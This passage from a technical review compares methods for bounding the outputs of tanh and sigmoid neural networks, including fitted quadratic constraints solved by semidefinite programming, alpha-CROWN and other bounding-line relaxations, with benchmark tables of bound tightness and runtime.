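They divide [−20, 20] into ten pieces. On the two tails, [−20, −6] and [6, 20], p is a constant. The other eight pieces have endpoints at 0, ±1, ±2.5, ±4 and ±6, and on each one p is a polynomial of degree seven that matches tanh at eight Chebyshev points, which lie closer together near the ends of the interval. The standard error bound for this kind of interpolation on [a, b] is

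2((b − a)/4)⁸/8! · (largest eighth derivative in absolute value).

On [0, 1], the eighth derivative of tanh reaches about 1,224, so the error is at most about 0.000001. Khalife and colleagues also allow for rounding in the coefficients of p.

The tail inequality shows what a proof on one piece looks like. On [6, 20], tanh(v) differs from 1 by at most ε = 0.0000123. With t = 1 − w,

0.2785 − vt = (0.2785 − 20ε) + (ε/40)(400 − v²) + (10/ε)(ε² − t²) + (ε/40)(v − 20t/ε)².

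All four terms are nonnegative when |v| ≤ 20 and |t| ≤ ε, so the inequality holds on the whole piece. Constant multipliers are enough here, but curved pieces may need polynomial ones.

Some polynomials are never negative but aren't sums of squares, so this test can reject a true candidate. All eight candidates for tanh passed. Together with 1 − w² ≥ 0, they give each neuron nine constraints.

A numerical solver satisfies the identity only up to rounding error. Khalife and colleagues also checked the constraints in Frama-C, a program-verification tool that can take rounding into account, but they left extending their own verification step to cover floating-point error for future work. The SDP for the network has the same weakness because its solver also uses floating-point arithmetic.

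The method also works for a straight line clipped at ±1, which needs no strip because its pieces are already polynomials. Four fitted constraints and the output bound describe it on [−5, 5]. Khalife and colleagues tested this description on a car's active suspension with a force limit of 100 N, computing an ellipsoid that the state never leaves. It lies inside the ellipsoid they obtained with a local sector, and its volume is about 11.5 times smaller, as calculated from their reported log-determinants of 9.71 and 14.60.

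### Results on random tanh networks

Khalife and colleagues tested the nine constraints on networks with two outputs and random weights, letting every input range over [−1, 1]. They generated 100 networks for each of 27 architectures, which combined 10, 20 or 40 inputs with two, four or six hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons. They used interval bound propagation to confirm that every pre-activation stayed within [−20, 20].

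They compared the result with those from three existing tools and from the same SDP using only the sector [0, 1] and the output bound. NNV and CORA carry sets of possible values through the network. NNV uses star sets and CORA uses zonotopes, both kinds of polytope. α-CROWN encloses each activation function between two straight lines and adjusts their slopes. The next table shows how much wider or narrower each output interval was than the one from the fitted constraints.

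| Inputs | Layers | Neurons per layer | Sector and output bound | NNV | α-CROWN | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 16 | +72.4% | +35.7% | −1.5% | +15.8% |
| 10 | 6 | 16 | +94.7% | +57.2% | −24.5% | +10.7% |
| 10 | 2 | 64 | +87.7% | +68.8% | +2.0% | +25.1% |
| 10 | 6 | 64 | +87.7% | +82.8% | +10.1% | +22.4% |
| 40 | 2 | 16 | +38.7% | +35.5% | +2.6% | +15.7% |
| 40 | 6 | 16 | +93.3% | +61.4% | −13.8% | +10.0% |
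| 40 | 2 | 64 | +73.0% | +65.4% | +18.7% | +22.7% |
| 40 | 6 | 64 | +84.4% | +87.6% | +24.8% | +29.1% |

Over all 27 architectures, CORA's intervals were 10.0% to 36.4% wider, and α-CROWN's ranged from 24.5% narrower to 26.6% wider. The SDP with generic constraints gave intervals 38.7% to 94.8% wider, so its intervals were wider than both tools' on every architecture. For tanh networks like these, an SDP was only worth using with better constraints.

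The improvement takes much more computation:

| Inputs, layers, neurons per layer | Fitted constraints (s) | Sector and output bound (s) | NNV (s) | α-CROWN (s) | CORA (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 16 | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 3.35 | 0.013 |
| 10, 6, 16 | 3.66 | 0.65 | 1.24 | 23.16 | 0.026 |
| 40, 2, 64 | 17.67 | 2.55 | 1.79 | 3.29 | 0.040 |
| 40, 6, 64 | 378.0 | 17.6 | 22.3 | 21.7 | 0.123 |

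The largest networks have 384 neurons, so the fitted constraints need 3,456 multipliers and the generic ones need 768. The SDP with the fitted constraints took about 21 times as long to solve as the one with the generic constraints. CORA took about 1/3,000 as long as the fitted SDP, but its intervals were 29% wider. Times for α-CROWN aren't directly comparable because it ran on a cloud GPU, while the other methods ran on a desktop computer.

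Khalife and colleagues ran the comparison themselves with 20 optimisation steps for α-CROWN, and more steps might have tightened its bounds. Their own bounds could probably improve too, because the SDP relied on interval propagation for the limits on each neuron. In their ReLU experiments, replacing those limits with limits from earlier SDPs narrowed the output intervals by 27% to 30%. They didn't test local sectors computed from each neuron's own interval, so the benchmark doesn't show how much of the gain over the generic pair could be achieved with simpler local constraints.

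### A trained aircraft controller

Random weights may behave differently from trained ones, and the paper includes only one trained tanh network. It controls a fixed-wing aircraft and has 27 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 neurons each and four outputs. Khalife and colleagues bounded its outputs in 360 directions, 180 in each of two planes.

On the trained network, the fitted constraints gave bounds about 6.4% tighter than NNV's and 1.2% tighter than α-CROWN's. The advantage over α-CROWN was larger on random networks with hidden layers of the same size, where α-CROWN's intervals were 2.0% wider with 10 inputs and 18.7% wider with 40. The SDPs took 28.5 seconds in total and α-CROWN took 3.6.

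The SDP time works out to 0.08 seconds per bound for the trained network, compared with 2.7 to 4.4 seconds for the random networks with the same hidden layers. The paper doesn't explain the difference, and one trained network is too little evidence to tell which figure is typical in practice.

### Enclosing the curve between two lines

α-CROWN's advantage on narrow, deep networks comes partly from how it treats the curve. Its predecessor CROWN, introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018), handles tanh, the sigmoid and arctan by looking at the signs of l and u, the limits on a neuron's input. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same rules for the sigmoid:

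| Interval [l, u] | Upper line | Lower line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ≤ l | Tangent at any point of the interval | Chord between the endpoints |
| u ≤ 0 | Chord between the endpoints | Tangent at any point of the interval |
| l < 0 < u | Line through the left endpoint, tangent to the curve at some d ≥ 0 | Line through the right endpoint, tangent to the curve at some d ≤ 0 |

The first two rows follow from the shape of the curve, which is concave for positive inputs and convex for negative ones. In the third row, the chord replaces a tangent line if the point of tangency would fall outside the interval.

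For the saturated tanh neuron with inputs in [2, 4], the chord and the tangent at 3 restrict w to between 0.982 and 0.995 at v = 3. The chord also gives the exact minimum, 0.964. Wide intervals are harder. For inputs in [−b, b], each line has to start at one end and clear the bend on the other side of the origin:

| b | Slope of both lines | Values of w allowed at v = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.816 | −0.055 to 0.055 |
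| 2 | 0.582 | −0.199 to 0.199 |
| 5 | 0.296 | −0.479 to 0.479 |
| 20 | 0.089 | −0.787 to 0.787 |

The sector [0, 1] forces w to be 0 at v = 0 on any interval. At b = 20, the lines also allow a negative output at v = 3, so the analysis may treat a neuron that is on as off, or give its output the wrong sign.

A neuron in a narrow layer has fewer incoming connections, so its interval tends to be shorter and the lines fit better. The fitted quadratics are the same for every neuron, whatever its interval, so they do better in wider layers, where the lines are looser. Depth probably helps α-CROWN relative to the SDP because α-CROWN uses its lines to compute each layer's intervals, while the SDP relied on interval propagation, whose errors accumulate.

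Two lines per neuron are enough to bound a network without a general-purpose solver. The calculation starts from the output and replaces each neuron by its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of its coefficient. It repeats this layer by layer until only the network's inputs remain. Take

f(x) = tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5

with x in [−0.5, 0.5]. An upper bound on f needs an upper line for the first neuron and a lower line for the second. The tangents at 1 and −1 give

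w₁ ≤ 0.762 + 0.420x and w₂ ≥ −0.762 + 0.420x.

Subtracting cancels x and gives f(x) ≤ 1.023, which is the exact maximum. For x in [−10, 10], the lines through the endpoints give −1.55 ≤ f(x) ≤ 1.13. The upper limit is tighter than the 1.5 obtained from the output bounds, but the lower limit is much looser than the exact −0.5 from a pair constraint linking the two neurons.

Proofs about neural Lyapunov functions also need bounds on the activation function's derivative, which is bell-shaped. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* splits the sigmoid's derivative at its inflection points, v = ±1.317, and bounds it with chords and tangents too. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) derives bounding lines for the whole derivative directly, instead of combining separate lines for the activation function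 and for the product in its derivative. With quadratic constraints, the derivative of tanh needs no new approximation, because it equals 1 − w², where w = tanh(v).

### Choosing the tangent

On an interval of positive inputs, every tangent gives a valid upper line, but the line that fits one neuron best doesn't always give the best final bound for the network. CROWN finds its tangents by binary search. In *Automated Design of Linear Bounding Functions for Sigmoidal Nonlinearities in Neural Networks* (2024), König, Zhang and colleagues tuned two settings of a simpler search separately for each verification problem. This raised the proven lower bound on the network's output by 25% on average over several benchmarks.

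Chevalier, Starkenburg and Dvijotham (2024), in *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification*, removed the search for the tangent point. The sigmoid has slope α where

2α(1 + cosh v) = 1, so v = ±arccosh(1/(2α) − 1).

The intercept is then β = σ(v) − αv, where v is positive for an upper line and negative for a lower one. A slope of 0.1 gives v = ±2.063, with intercepts of 0.681 for the upper line and 0.319 for the lower. Because β is an explicit function of α, a gradient method can adjust the slopes for all neurons together while keeping every line tangent to the curve.

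The slopes must be limited because a tangent can cross the curve elsewhere in the interval [l, u]. If the tangent at u is at or below the curve at l, the best upper line is the chord. The published test for this case compares the inputs instead of the sigmoid's values and is never satisfied, so a program that copies it could use an invalid line.

Chevalier and colleagues compared their method with α-CROWN on random sigmoid networks with four hidden layers. Their bounds ranged from 33% looser to 28% tighter than α-CROWN's, and both extremes occurred in networks with 5 or 10 neurons per layer. With 500 or 1,000 neurons per layer, their bounds were always tighter, but by about 1% at most. Their method was 8 times faster on the largest networks and 360 times faster on the smallest. Chevalier and colleagues attribute the looser results to their starting intervals, which came from interval propagation.

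Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, start from any slope m and shift the line until it clears the curve. The upper line is mv + b, where b is the largest value of φ(v) − mv on the interval. For tanh, this maximum occurs at an endpoint or where the derivative equals m, which is at

v = ±artanh(√(1 − m)).

On [−1, 3] with m = 0.25, the points to check are −1, 1.317 and 3. The largest value of tanh(v) − 0.25v is 0.537 and the smallest is −0.512, so tanh lies between 0.25v − 0.512 and 0.25v + 0.537. The paper prints arctan instead of artanh. In this example, the misprint would lower the upper line to 0.25v + 0.435, which cuts through the curve.

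Kern and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers with six layers of 500 neurons. For each of 100 images of handwritten digits, they tried to prove that changing every pixel by up to 8/255 could not change the classification.

| | Sigmoid | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| α-CROWN, initial lines | 27 | 10 |
| Shifted lines, initial | 29 | 16 |
| α-CROWN, optimised | 33 | 20 |
| Shifted lines, optimised | 33 | 21 |
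| Time for α-CROWN, optimised (s) | 3,185 | 3,579 |
| Time for shifted lines, optimised (s) | 4,966 | 4,953 |

After optimisation, the two methods are practically equal on both functions. Kern and colleagues advertise up to 7.8 times as many proofs as earlier methods, but that ratio matches their result for v·tanh(v), which doesn't saturate. Their method offers more for less common saturating functions, such as 1 − exp(−eᵛ), which rises from 0 to 1 without the sigmoid's symmetry. The shifted lines proved 32 of 100 cases for this function, compared with 24 for the best earlier method. α-CROWN failed on it with numerical errors.

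### Polynomial optimisation on the whole network

Khalife and colleagues use polynomial multipliers only to prove the constraints for a single neuron. They do this once, and the SDP for the network still has constant multipliers. Newton and Papachristodoulou use polynomial multipliers in the proof for the whole network, with two sectors for each sigmoid or tanh neuron.

The matrices grow quickly with the degree of the proof. For two neighbouring layers of eight neurons, a quadratic proof needs a matrix with 17 rows, one for each neuron and one for the constant. A proof of degree four also needs a row for every product of two neurons' outputs, which brings the total to 153 rows before any simplification.

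In tests on random sigmoid and tanh networks with eight neurons per layer, the sparse method with the lowest-degree multipliers handled deeper networks than the earlier non-sparse version. With multipliers of degree two, the sparse method scaled worse than that version.

Newton and Papachristodoulou also computed output bounds for a sigmoid network with ten layers of 50 neurons and a tanh network with twelve layers of five. The bounds were tight, but they were compared only with those from interval propagation. The sigmoid network's output was also almost the same for every input, so a tight bound is less impressive. Their ReLU example allowed a stronger comparison, in which multipliers of degree two gave nearly exact bounds and the ordinary S-procedure did not.

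Their use of sparsity could also help with the fitted constraints, each of which involves a single neuron. For the largest networks in Khalife and colleagues' benchmark, the decomposition described earlier would replace one matrix of 425 rows with blocks of at most 129. They don't report trying it, so the method may need much less time than the 378 seconds.
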